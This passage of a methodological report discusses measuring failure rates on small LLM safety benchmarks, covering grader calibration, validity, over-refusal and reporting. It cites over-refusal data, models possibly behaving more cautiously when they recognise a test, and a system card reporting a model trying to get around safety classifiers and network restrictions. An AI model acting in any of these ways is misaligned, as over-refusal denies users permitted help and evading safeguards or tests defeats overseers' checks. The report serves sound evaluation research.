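| 20 | 0 | 98% | 0.74 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 98% | 0.79 | 5% |
| 0 | 20 | 98% | 0.82 | 7% |

The grader with the highest kappa overstates the rate by two percentage points, while the unbiased one has a lower kappa.

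Agreement between two model graders is weaker evidence still. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used two models to grade the same 250 responses. They agreed on 95.2%, with a kappa of 0.67, and flagged 21 and 19 responses as unsafe. The paper treats the similar totals as a sign that its rates don't depend on one grader's calibration. But these figures imply that only 14 responses were flagged by both graders, and 12 by just one. If both graders overlook the same subtle harms, their totals will match and both will be too low. The paper's comparison with a human annotator, on 185 responses, is better evidence.

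### Checking the grader against human labels

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator needs people to label some of the responses, including some that the grader passed, without seeing the grader's verdicts. In the example with 10,000 responses, reviewers who read only the 474 flagged ones would remove all 294 false alarms but would not find the 20 failures that the grader missed.

The way the evaluator draws the sample also affects the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose reviewers read 50 flagged and 50 passed responses. About 19 of the flagged ones are real failures, and the passed ones are probably all harmless. Calculated directly from these 100 responses, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 50/81, or 62%. The true values are 90% and 97%. The evaluator can correct the specificity by weighting each response by the number it represents, here about 9.5 for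 a flagged response and 191 for a passed one. Weighting brings specificity back to 97%, but sensitivity stays at 100% because a sample of only 50 passed responses is unlikely to include a missed failure.

An alternative is to collect known failures from other sources, such as less safe models. This is valid only if the grader recognises the tested model's failures as well as it recognises the collected ones.

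The estimated error rates have sampling errors of their own. If people label m₁ failures and m₀ other responses to measure the grader, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

SE = √(q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁)/(Se + Sp − 1)

where q is the observed rate and p the corrected one. Take 47 flagged responses out of 1,000, and a grader that flagged 90 of 100 known failures and 3 of 100 harmless responses. If its error rates were known exactly, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points. Estimating them from those 200 labels raises it to 2.1, and uncertainty about specificity accounts for 86% of the variance.

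Lee and colleagues turn this formula into an interval by adding small amounts to the counts, much as the Agresti-Coull method does. In the example, the interval runs from 0% to 5.5%. It is much wider than the uncorrected Wilson interval of 3.6% to 6.2% but, unlike the Wilson interval, it contains the true rate of 2%.

They also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between failures and harmless responses. When failures are rare, most labels should go to harmless responses. Their rule would give about 17 of the 200 labels to failures and 183 to harmless responses, which would reduce the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.6.

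Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with a much worse grader, which correctly graded 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. They simulated 10,000 studies at each of 21 true accuracies, and every study had 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw grades almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies where the grader's errors cancelled out.

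### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the grader to improve them. People label a random sample of the model's responses, and the evaluator calculates

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in the sample)

If the sample happens to contain fewer flagged responses than usual, it probably also contains fewer failures, so the second term raises the estimate. Prediction-powered inference originally set λ to 1. A refinement, PPI++, uses the λ that minimises the variance. A λ near 0 means the grader adds almost nothing.

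*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, a well-tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest variance that theory allows. That minimum is still fairly high when failures are rare. With the example grader and a true rate of 2%, the best λ is about 0.38, and even an unlimited number of automatic grades reduces the variance by only a third, so 200 human labels with automatic grades are about as informative as 300 without them.

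PPI++ has the same problem as the Wald interval when the labelled sample contains no failures. The fitted λ is then zero, and so is the usual standard error.

### When the grader's errors differ between models

Rogan-Gladen requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the labelled responses as on the test responses, but the failure rates can differ. PPI++ requires the labelled responses to be a representative sample of the test responses. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen because evaluators often reuse old labels, collected when the failure rate was different.

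*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when the grader's error rates change as well. Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with known answers, so he could compare each method's result with the truth. The table gives Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
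|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models with shared error rates gave a worse result than the raw one, with high confidence in the wrong direction. PPI++ gave the right direction, but its interval did not contain the true difference. In maths, the two values of J did not differ significantly, but the shared correction still showed a difference where there was practically none. Fiedler recommends checking the grader on each model separately, and making a weaker claim when J is low or varies.

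These were capability tests, but the same problem can arise for safety. Suppose two models both fail 2% of the time. One gives short refusals, which the grader scores with 99% specificity, and the other gives long safe answers, which it scores with 95% specificity. If sensitivity is 90% for both, the observed rates are 2.8% and 6.7%. Correcting both with the average specificity of 97% gives −0.3% and 4.3%, so the correction widens the gap between two equally safe models.

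A grader can be equally accurate on two systems with the same true rate and still produce different reported rates. Chouldechova and colleagues, who treat valid measurement as a condition for comparing rates, give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the expected observed rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a report that two graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm.

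### When people disagree

All these corrections rely on the human labels being correct. Some disagreements between annotators are accidental mistakes, and adding annotators helps with those. If three annotators each independently flag 2% of harmless responses by mistake, the majority wrongly flags only about 0.1% of them.

Other disagreements are about what counts as harmful, and a majority vote only hides them. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 responses and resolved their disagreements, but still classed 108 (45%) as ambiguous or partial. That share isn't typical, because the sample was chosen to include many responses on which automatic graders had disagreed. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the remaining 132 responses. Its accuracy on the other 108 is undefined until someone decides how to count them.

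A stricter or looser boundary between labels can change a published result. Larsen had two models grade the same responses, and for Llama 3.1 8B the share of prompts whose labels changed was 32% with one grader and 27.3% with the other. The largest group of disagreements was 1,580 responses that one grader labeled refusals and the other labeled partial compliance.

Written guidelines reduce this problem. Vidgen and colleagues revised theirs over several rounds and told annotators to apply them instead of their own views. That makes the labels more consistent, but a reader who defines failure differently may still want a different count. For a set of 100 prompts, an evaluator can report clear failures and borderline responses separately, for example "1 clear failure and 2 borderline responses".

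People can also disagree with the labels on the prompts. In Neuwinger and colleagues' study, human raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. A model may therefore be right to refuse a prompt labeled "benign", and Neuwinger and colleagues warn that the over-refusal rates they report may be too high.

### Errors, empty replies and blocked outputs

Some prompts produce no response to grade, or a response without a grade. What to do depends on the cause:

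- **A technical error**, such as a lost connection, reveals nothing about the model. The evaluator should rerun the prompt and, if that keeps failing, report it as missing.
- **A block by the provider's filter** protects the user, so it counts as a non-failure in a test of the whole product. In a test of the model alone, the response is missing.
- **An empty or garbled reply** counts as a non-failure when the test measures harmful output, as in SimpleSafetyTests. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) gives its graders the same rule for incoherent or nonsensical answers.
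- **A missing grade** says nothing about whether the response was harmful. A person should supply the label.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) is an example of the last case. Its grader checked whether responses matched an expected unsafe answer, and returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses. The analysis counted these as "false", so the reported share of matches could be up to five percentage points too low.

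Dropping missing responses from the denominator is safe only if they would have failed as often as the rest. That is doubtful for blocked outputs, because filters target harmful content. If a model fails once in 90 graded responses and another ten are missing, the failure rate is 1.1% with the missing responses dropped. Over all 100 prompts, the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 11%, a range that can be reported in one line.

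### Full review or statistical correction

For a benchmark of 100 prompts with one run each, people should label all 100 responses. The calibration set in the example needed 200 human labels, twice as many.

Lee and colleagues compare two uses of a fixed number of human labels, calibrating an automatic grader and estimating the failure rate directly, assuming unlimited automatic grades. By their formula, if the true failure rate is 2% and the grader is equally accurate on failures and harmless responses, that accuracy must exceed 98% before calibrating the grader beats labelling random responses by hand. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for calibration to win at any true rate. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for calibration to win at at least some true rates.

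Full review requires trained annotators to read disturbing material, a burden that the variance doesn't reflect. With 15 models and 20 runs per prompt, a benchmark of this size produces 30,000 responses, which makes automatic grading hard to avoid.

Evaluators can also combine the two by having people read every flagged response and a random sample of the passed ones. In the example with 1,000 responses, they would read 47 flagged responses and confirm about 18 failures. If they also read 200 of the 953 passed responses and found no failures, the passed responses could still contain up to about 14 failures by the rule of three, so the failure rate on this set could be from 1.8% to 3.2%. With only 100 responses, people can read all of them, which removes that uncertainty.

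## What does a single-turn result leave untested?

If people have labelled all 100 responses correctly, the failure count is right, but most readers want to know about situations the test didn't include. External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the test conditions. The table lists claims from narrowest to widest, with the extra evidence each one needs.

| The claim covers | Extra evidence needed |
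|---|---|
| The same prompts in the same configuration | Repeated runs, unless the model is deterministic |
| Similar prompts | An interval, and ideally new prompts written in the same way |
| Other wordings and languages | Paraphrases and translations, analysed as clusters |
| Longer conversations | Multi-turn tests, including some with harmless users |
| Determined adversaries | Attacks that adapt to the model's replies, with the number of attempts stated |
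| Agents with tools | Records of what the model did as well as what it wrote |
| The deployed product | Tests of the whole product, and monitoring of real use |

### From these prompts to similar ones

Even the narrowest claim from a single-turn result applies only to the configuration tested. DeLeeuw (2026) gave 75 biology prompts, some harmless and some hazardous, to Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model. The model refused 65 with the usual chat formatting, which marks where the user's message begins and ends, and none without it. Limiting replies to 80 tokens also reduced refusals to zero.

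Average results on blunt requests seem to carry over fairly well from one prompt set to another. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a leaderboard that runs several safety benchmarks on the same models. The mean pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests and two other sets of harmful requests were all between 92% and 94%. On HarmBench, which also contains copyright requests and requests embedded in longer scenarios, the mean was only 67%. SimpleSafetyTests would therefore have been a good guide to the average on other blunt sets and a poor guide to HarmBench. (These are averages over models, so individual models could still do much better on one set than on another.)

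A result may not carry over even to very similar prompts if the model saw the originals in training. The count for the 100 prompts would still be correct, but the model might have learned to refuse those particular prompts. SimpleSafetyTests dates from 2023, so current models could easily have trained on it.

An evaluator can check for this by writing new prompts in the same way and comparing the failure rates, but small sets detect only large effects. If a model fails none of the 100 old prompts, it must fail at least six of 100 new ones for Fisher's exact test to give p < 0.05. A rise from 0% to 4% would probably go undetected.

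Keeping prompts private reduces the risk. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on biology requests and withheld the text of the 15 most dangerous requests. They published a hash of each, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone who later obtains the text confirm that it hasn't changed. But most readers can't judge whether the withheld prompts are any good. The prompts also aren't fully private, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model has to send them to its provider.

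### Other wordings and longer conversations

Translating a prompt can reveal failures that the original wording doesn't, as it did for Olmo-3.1-32B in Neuwinger and colleagues' study. Small changes of wording within one language can also affect whether a model refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that over-refusal benchmarks mostly test each prompt separately, so they measure how often a model refuses but not whether a rewording with the same meaning would have changed its response.

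The evidence on longer conversations is mixed:

- In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), safety scores stayed stable over several turns in which users clarified that their purpose was harmless. The usefulness score rose from 1.72 to 2.56.
- In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third.
- In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), models' single-turn and multi-turn scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. GLM-4-32B came sixth on single-turn prompts and first on conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

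These results are compatible, because what the user does in later turns matters more than the number of turns. A correlation of 0.73 means a single-turn ranking is better than no ranking but unreliable for choosing between models ranked close together.

The usefulness result also suggests that single-turn tests can exaggerate over-refusal. These tests end at the first refusal, but a real user whose harmless request is declined can explain it and try again.

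Some failures can't occur in a single turn. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks with text and images, the user pursues the same harmless task throughout a conversation, and whether the next step is safe depends on something the user did or mentioned earlier. No message is a harmful request, so a model that always refuses harmful requests could still give dangerous advice.

### Adversaries and agents

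A single-turn result doesn't show whether a model stays safe when a determined adversary keeps trying after a refusal. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 adversarial dialogues in English and Chinese and found that safety scores dropped significantly after the fourth turn.

Their highest attack success rate, 69.6%, isn't comparable with a single-turn failure rate. Each dialogue gets the score of its worst turn, and a score below 7 out of 10 counts as a successful attack, so longer dialogues have more chances to fail. The dialogues were also fixed in advance, with replies written by other models, so the attacker couldn't react to the model under test. A real adversary can, so this claim needs testers who adapt. Even the best testers can show only that they didn't succeed within a given number of attempts.

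An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by running code or using a web browser. A model's refusal of openly harmful requests in a chat may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 17 models' refusal of such requests with their safety scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, and found a correlation of +0.24. With so few models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.3 to +0.65. A fairly strong relationship is therefore still possible, but the result gives no reason to use the chat score instead of testing the agent.

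LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that, on the company's own benchmark, agents refused a significant share of routine tasks and failed to recognise many concealed threats. LatchBio attributes both errors to refusals that depend more on the wording of a request than on the underlying biology.

The failure can also be an action that nobody requested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that when the company monitored its internal use of the model, Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. In each case it was trying to complete the user's task. A single-reply test can't detect such behaviour because it gives the model no tools or network access.

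Even a test with tools would need to be large to catch these attempts. They occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and at a rate of exactly 0.01%, 1,000 independent completions would contain none about 90% of the time.

Agents' failures also vary widely in severity. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts returning a result in the wrong format with deleting a production database. Each counts as one failure in a plain failure rate. The comment recommends running each task several times and publishing worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity alongside the average.

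### The deployed product

Users usually reach a model through a product that adds a system prompt, and often a filter that blocks some requests or responses. These additions can make the product safer than the single-turn figure suggests. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface without a system prompt. The instructions helped in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

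A system prompt written for another purpose can change the result too. Weidener and colleagues retested five models on 36 of their prompts with four alternative system prompts. Across the system prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. For models like those three, a refusal rate from one system prompt is weak evidence about a product that uses another.

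Content filters make it hard to tell whether an evaluator has measured the model or the filtered service. In *RefusalBench*, a content filter blocked the 15 dangerous prompts every time they were sent to any of the four Claude models, so every attempt counted as a refusal. The result is good evidence about the service customers receive, but it doesn't show how the models would have replied without the filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret their figures as describing a way of accessing a model. This distinction matters even more for an open model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the original provider's filter.

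### Models that recognise a test

Training can also teach a model to respond more cautiously to prompts that look like a test. Blunt requests without any context may be easy to recognise as one. Suppose that a model fails on 1% of the harmful requests that it recognises as tests and on 5% of the others. If it recognises 80% of the benchmark prompts and 10% of real harmful requests, then

benchmark failure rate = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

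failure rate in real use = 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%

Neither more prompts nor more careful grading would close this gap.

There is little good evidence on how large the effect is for harmful requests. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* tested for a change in harmful compliance, but its result was tentative. An evaluator can put each request in both a test-like and a realistic context and compare the results for each one. A difference wouldn't prove that the model recognised the test, because a realistic context can also make a request seem more legitimate. Monitoring real use avoids the problem, but few people outside the developer can do it.

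### Does refusing blunt requests measure safety?

Construct validity is how well a test measures the attribute people take it to measure. For a single-turn benchmark, that attribute might be "safety", or the narrower tendency to refuse harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues use a strict definition, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

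Stewart and colleagues applied this approach to refusal of harmful requests. They used HarmBench results for 81 models on 398 items because SimpleSafetyTests is saturated, meaning that almost every model on HELM Safety passes almost every item and the results vary too little to analyse. If a single tendency to refuse explained the HarmBench results, one number per model, together with the properties of each item, should predict which items each model passes.

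To test this, they fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the remaining 20%. The best version with one number per AI model had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. Using three numbers, for direct requests, requests in longer scenarios and copyright requests, reduced the error to 0.258, and using seven, one per harm domain, gave 0.255. So a HarmBench score seems to combine several tendencies, and two AI models with the same score can have different weaknesses. The number of tendencies is less certain, since three and seven predict about equally well. SimpleSafetyTests has no copyright requests or long scenarios, so it may be more uniform, but nobody can check that while nearly all the AI models pass.

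The grader's definition of failure can also change the attribute being measured. Vidgen and colleagues counted unsafe content as failure. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses the same prompts, but its grader sorts responses into "answer" and "refusal", with refusal as the correct result. Two papers can therefore report SimpleSafetyTests scores that measure different things.

A program that declines every request would never fail on SimpleSafetyTests, even though it exercises no judgement. The score therefore lacks construct validity as a measure of good judgement about safety. A score based only on harmful prompts is still valid for showing whether a model avoids helping with blunt harmful requests.

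### Harmful and harmless requests together

The remedy is to test harmless requests as well and publish both results side by side. *RefusalBench* shows how useful this can be. Its main set has 47 protein-design tasks, each in a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version that differ mainly in the target protein. The benign version concerns a human protein without any biosecurity flags. The dual-use version concerns a toxin or a dangerous pathogen, but has a legitimate research purpose. A separate set has 15 clearly dangerous prompts. Every model received every prompt five times.

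Eight models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts:

| Model | Clearly dangerous: refused | Dual-use: refused | Benign: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 88% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
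| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95% | 91% |

Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard gives the same range, 3% to 91%, but covers nine models. The company added Claude Opus 4.8, at 57%, after the paper's results were final and with two of the three graders replaced.

A test with only the dangerous prompts would make the eight models look almost equally good. It would have missed the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, when the refusal rate more than doubled on benign prompts and stayed at 100% on dangerous ones. But the "at least 95%" is an observed rate. There are only 15 distinct dangerous prompts, so even a perfect result is compatible with failure on up to 18% of similar prompts.

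The dual-use column is harder to interpret. Weidener and colleagues count refusing these prompts as correct in their main analysis, so Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly. But one of the prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step toward an antidote. Someone who thinks researchers should get such help would count many of these refusals as mistakes. Before using a set like this, an evaluator has to decide how a model should respond to each prompt.

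Weidener and colleagues summarise each model with Youden's J, here the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A program that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. J therefore doesn't reward blanket refusal, but it gives both errors the same weight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a J of 0.68 when the clearly dangerous prompts are used as the harmful set. A model that refused 68% of those prompts and no harmless ones would have the same J but be much more dangerous. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* argues that an institution where mistakes could be severe may reasonably accept more over-refusal, but readers need both rates to make that choice.

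Over-refusal rates also have limited external validity. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of Anthropic's harmless prompts. The same model refused 33% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also found less over-refusal than *RefusalBench* did. Almost every model it tested answered almost every benign biology query, and even the most cautious answered 75%. Most of the wrongly refused queries were close to dangerous topics. The benign prompts in *RefusalBench* use the same task wording as the dual-use ones, so they may be unusually close to dangerous requests.

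The harmless prompts therefore need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones, because easy ones have the same saturation problem as blunt harmful requests. According to the commentary, the corresponding rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.05%. Distinguishing that from 0.23% with 80% power would take about 6,800 independent prompts per model. An evaluator with 100 prompts would learn more from harmless requests that look risky, such as the 250 in XSTest, which also has 200 harmful prompts.

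### When a small set is enough

The best argument for small sets is that they detect gross failures quickly and with little effort. If a model fails on 10% of prompts like those in the set, the chance that 100 independent prompts produce no failures is about 1 in 38,000. At 5%, it is about 1 in 170. One person who spends a minute on each response can read all 100 in under two hours, and will notice problems that a score leaves out, such as garbled text or a warning followed by full instructions.

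Saturated single-turn tests are no longer useful for comparing models that nearly always pass, but they can still catch large failures. In *RefusalBench*, 15 prompts were enough to show that Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 hardly ever refused clearly dangerous requests, with each refusing once in 75 runs. A small set would also immediately catch a failure like Gemma's, which went from 65 refusals to none when the chat formatting was missing. A mistake in a product's setup could easily cause the same failure.

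A small set is enough when a bad result leads to more work and a good result leads only to the next test. A developer can use one to stop a faulty version before paying for expensive tests, or to check that a new system prompt hasn't disabled refusals. An organisation choosing among 30 open models can use a small set to discard the worst. In these cases a false alarm wastes a few hours, and later tests can still catch a failure the small set missed.

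A good result on a small benchmark isn't enough to justify releasing a model to the public, giving it access to tools or choosing it over another model that also rarely fails. It also provides little evidence about rare but catastrophic harms.

Developers should also be careful about reusing the same set during training. Suppose that ten versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 100 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest failures. If the results are independent, the chosen version has about a 31% chance of failing at most once, compared with 4% for a version picked in advance. The developer can still use the set to choose a version, but should estimate that version's failure rate on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

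## What should a report disclose about its scope and limitations?

A report should state how many times each prompt ran, who graded the responses and which comparisons the evaluator thought of only after seeing the results. Readers can calculate an interval from the number of unsafe responses and the total, but they can't work out these other facts from the counts. Without them, readers can't tell whether "2.5% unsafe" comes from 120 separate prompts or from a few prompts repeated many times. For a small benchmark, all the information readers need fits on about a page.

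### Ten things to report

1. The claim and its estimand. The report should state the conclusion in one sentence and make clear whether it covers only these prompts or similar ones too. If a deterministic model fails on 3 of 120 prompts, its benchmark rate is exactly 2.5%, but its generalised rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 7.1%.
2. The origin, selection and size of the prompt set. Selection alone can decide a comparison. Suppose that two deterministic models each fail on 5% of a large pool of prompts, and that their failures are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only prompts on which the first model failed, that model will have a failure rate of 100% and the other about 5%, although they are equally safe on the pool.
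3. The failures and prompts in each category. With these counts, readers can apply their own weights and see whether one category produced most of the failures.
4. The model version, test date, system prompt and settings. A model can change while its name stays the same. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures at launch. If the provider runs a content filter, the report should state whether it was on.
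5. The number of runs per prompt, and the rule for combining them. Repeats, paraphrases and translations add less information than new prompts, so the report should also give the number of base prompts.
6. The grader and its validation. This means the written criterion, the people or model that applied it, and the grader's misses and false alarms against human labels as two separate counts. For a model grader, it also means the version and the instructions.
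7. Exclusions, with the reason for each and whether the evaluator had already seen the responses. If responses are missing, the report should also give the lowest and highest rates that they could have produced.
8. The interval method, the confidence level and the unit that the evaluator treated as independent.
9. Which analyses the evaluator planned and which came afterwards. An evaluator who tries four definitions of failure and publishes the one with the lowest rate has used the same data as one who fixed the definition in advance, but the published rate is biased downwards. Readers need to know about the other three.
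10. Known limitations, and whether each one probably makes the rate too high or too low.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds the evaluator's relationship with the developer to the information a report should disclose. This matters more for a small set because a few judgement calls can change the failure rate substantially. With three failures in 120 prompts, reclassifying two borderline responses as failures raises the rate from 2.5% to 4.2%, and reclassifying two of the failures as safe lowers it to 0.8%.

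### A worked report

Suppose that an outside group tests a chatbot, Model M, on 120 prompts, with 15 in each of eight harm categories. (The model and results are invented.) It fails on three, two about fraud and one about weapons. The previous version failed on six. A careless evaluator might write:

> Model M is 97.5% safe. It is completely safe in six of eight harm categories but fails 13.3% of the time on fraud. It is twice as safe as the previous version.

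The results don't support any of these claims. The 97.5% is the share of one kind of harmful request that the model handled safely, reported without an interval, and "safe" covers much more than that. The six "completely safe" categories each had 0 failures in 15 prompts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 20.4%. The supposed weakness on fraud is based on two failures. If three failures were spread at random across 120 prompts, at least two would land in the same category 33% of the time. The two versions' totals differ by only three, so the exact McNemar test can't give a significant result, no matter which prompts changed.

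A corrected version might read:

> Model M (version of 1 September 2026) gave harmful content in response to 3 of 120 English prompts that openly ask for help with serious harm (2.5%; 95% Wilson interval for similar prompts, 0.9% to 7.1%). The evaluators wrote the prompts for this test and removed four others beforehand because reviewers disagreed about whether an answer would be harmful. On 14 September they ran each prompt once on this version and once on an older one, at temperature 1.0 with no system prompt. Two people labelled every response, and a third settled four disagreements. Counting two borderline responses as failures would give 5 of 120 (4.2%; 1.8% to 9.4%). Four prompts produced a failure only from the old version and one only from the new (exact McNemar p = 0.38). The update could have changed the failure rate by anything from a 2.0-point increase to a 7.7-point reduction,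 so the test doesn't show whether it helped. The evaluators planned this comparison in advance, but decided to look at individual categories only after seeing the results. The failure rate is probably higher for disguised requests. The set has no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the model refuses too often. The developer did not pay for the test.

The category table goes underneath, in alphabetical order:

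| Category | Failures | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 0/15 | 0% to 20.4% |
| Cybercrime | 0/15 | 0% to 20.4% |
| Drugs | 0/15 | 0% to 20.4% |
| Fraud | 2/15 | 3.7% to 37.9% |
| Harassment | 0/15 | 0% to 20.4% |
| Self-harm | 0/15 | 0% to 20.4% |
| Violence | 0/15 | 0% to 20.4% |
| Weapons | 1/15 | 1.2% to 29.8% |
| All | 3/120 | 0.9% to 7.1% |

(The intervals have no correction for the number of categories.)

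The corrected version is several times longer, and most people will quote only one sentence of it. The first sentence should therefore include the count, the kind of prompt and the interval, so that it makes sense on its own.

### Limitations that change the reading

Many reports end with a caveat like "No benchmark covers every risk, and results may not generalise to all settings." This is true of every benchmark, so it doesn't help readers interpret a report's specific results.

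A specific limitation can change what readers conclude from a result. For example, if an automatic grader, rather than people, had flagged three of Model M's 120 responses, the report might include this sentence: "In a check on 100 harmless responses, the grader wrongly flagged three." At that rate, the grader would flag an average of 3.6 out of 120 responses from a model that never failed, and at least three about 70% of the time. The three flags would therefore not be enough to conclude that Model M failed at all until a person had checked those responses.

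One way to spot a generic disclaimer is to ask whether it could appear unchanged in a report on a different benchmark. A useful limitation names a feature of this test and the direction in which it probably moves the rate. Some common ones are:

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model may have trained on the prompts | Too low for new prompts |
| Every prompt states its harmful purpose openly | Too low for disguised requests |
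| The test had no system prompt, but the product has safety instructions | Probably too high for the product |
| The evaluator counted filtered responses as non-failures | Too low for the model without its filter |
| The grader sometimes flags harmless responses | Too high when failures are rare |
| The evaluator chose prompts on which an older model had failed | Too high for ordinary prompts, especially for the older model |

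If one limitation of a test raises the failure rate and another lowers it, the evaluator shouldn't suggest that they cancel out without evidence about the size of each effect. The evaluator should also say when the direction of an effect is unknown.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes a short disclosure form and recommends that evaluators who can't satisfy a field state what the score doesn't support. For contamination, "not controlled" is an acceptable answer, because most evaluations don't control for every form of it and admitting this makes the score easier to interpret. Likewise, an evaluator who can't break the results down by difficulty should disclose that the model's good responses may all be to the easy prompts. This advice seems right for small safety sets, where evaluators often lack the resources for a proper contamination check. But the report's claims also have to reflect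 the limitation. If an appendix says "not controlled", the summary shouldn't describe how the model handles unfamiliar requests.

### What current guidance asks for

No official guidance seems to address small sets of harmful requests directly, but several documents overlap with the ten items. The closest in subject is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices for voluntary adoption, the last part of which covers how to analyze and report results. One practice is to report qualified claims, meaning conclusions stated with their conditions and uncertainty. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early October.

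NIST AI 800-3, which separates benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For Model M, the main assumptions are that the 120 prompts are independent, that they resemble the wider group of prompts the claim covers, and that the annotators' labels are correct. A report can state these in a sentence or two, and a reader who rejects one then knows which conclusions to discount.

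The third document is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 24 July 2026. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union, and wrote the guidance mainly for outside evaluators. A footnote in it describes a European requirement. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security, and under Appendix 3 of that chapter, model evaluations must meet three standards: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. (Internal validity means that the result reflects the model's behaviour and not a flaw in the test.)

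| Document | Is it binding? | What helps with a small safety set | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | No, and it is still a draft | Qualified claims | It focuses on capabilities, so evaluators have to adapt it to refusals and harmful output |
| NIST AI 800-3 | No | A stated estimand and stated assumptions | Its examples are capability tests of 22 models, and a single model with three failures can't support the mixed models it demonstrates |
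| The network's *Best Practice* | No | Checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample | Refusal testing, the design of new benchmarks and the interpretation of results |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Developers sign it voluntarily, but can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is law | Three standards for the evaluation as a whole | The three terms don't by themselves determine how many prompts are enough |

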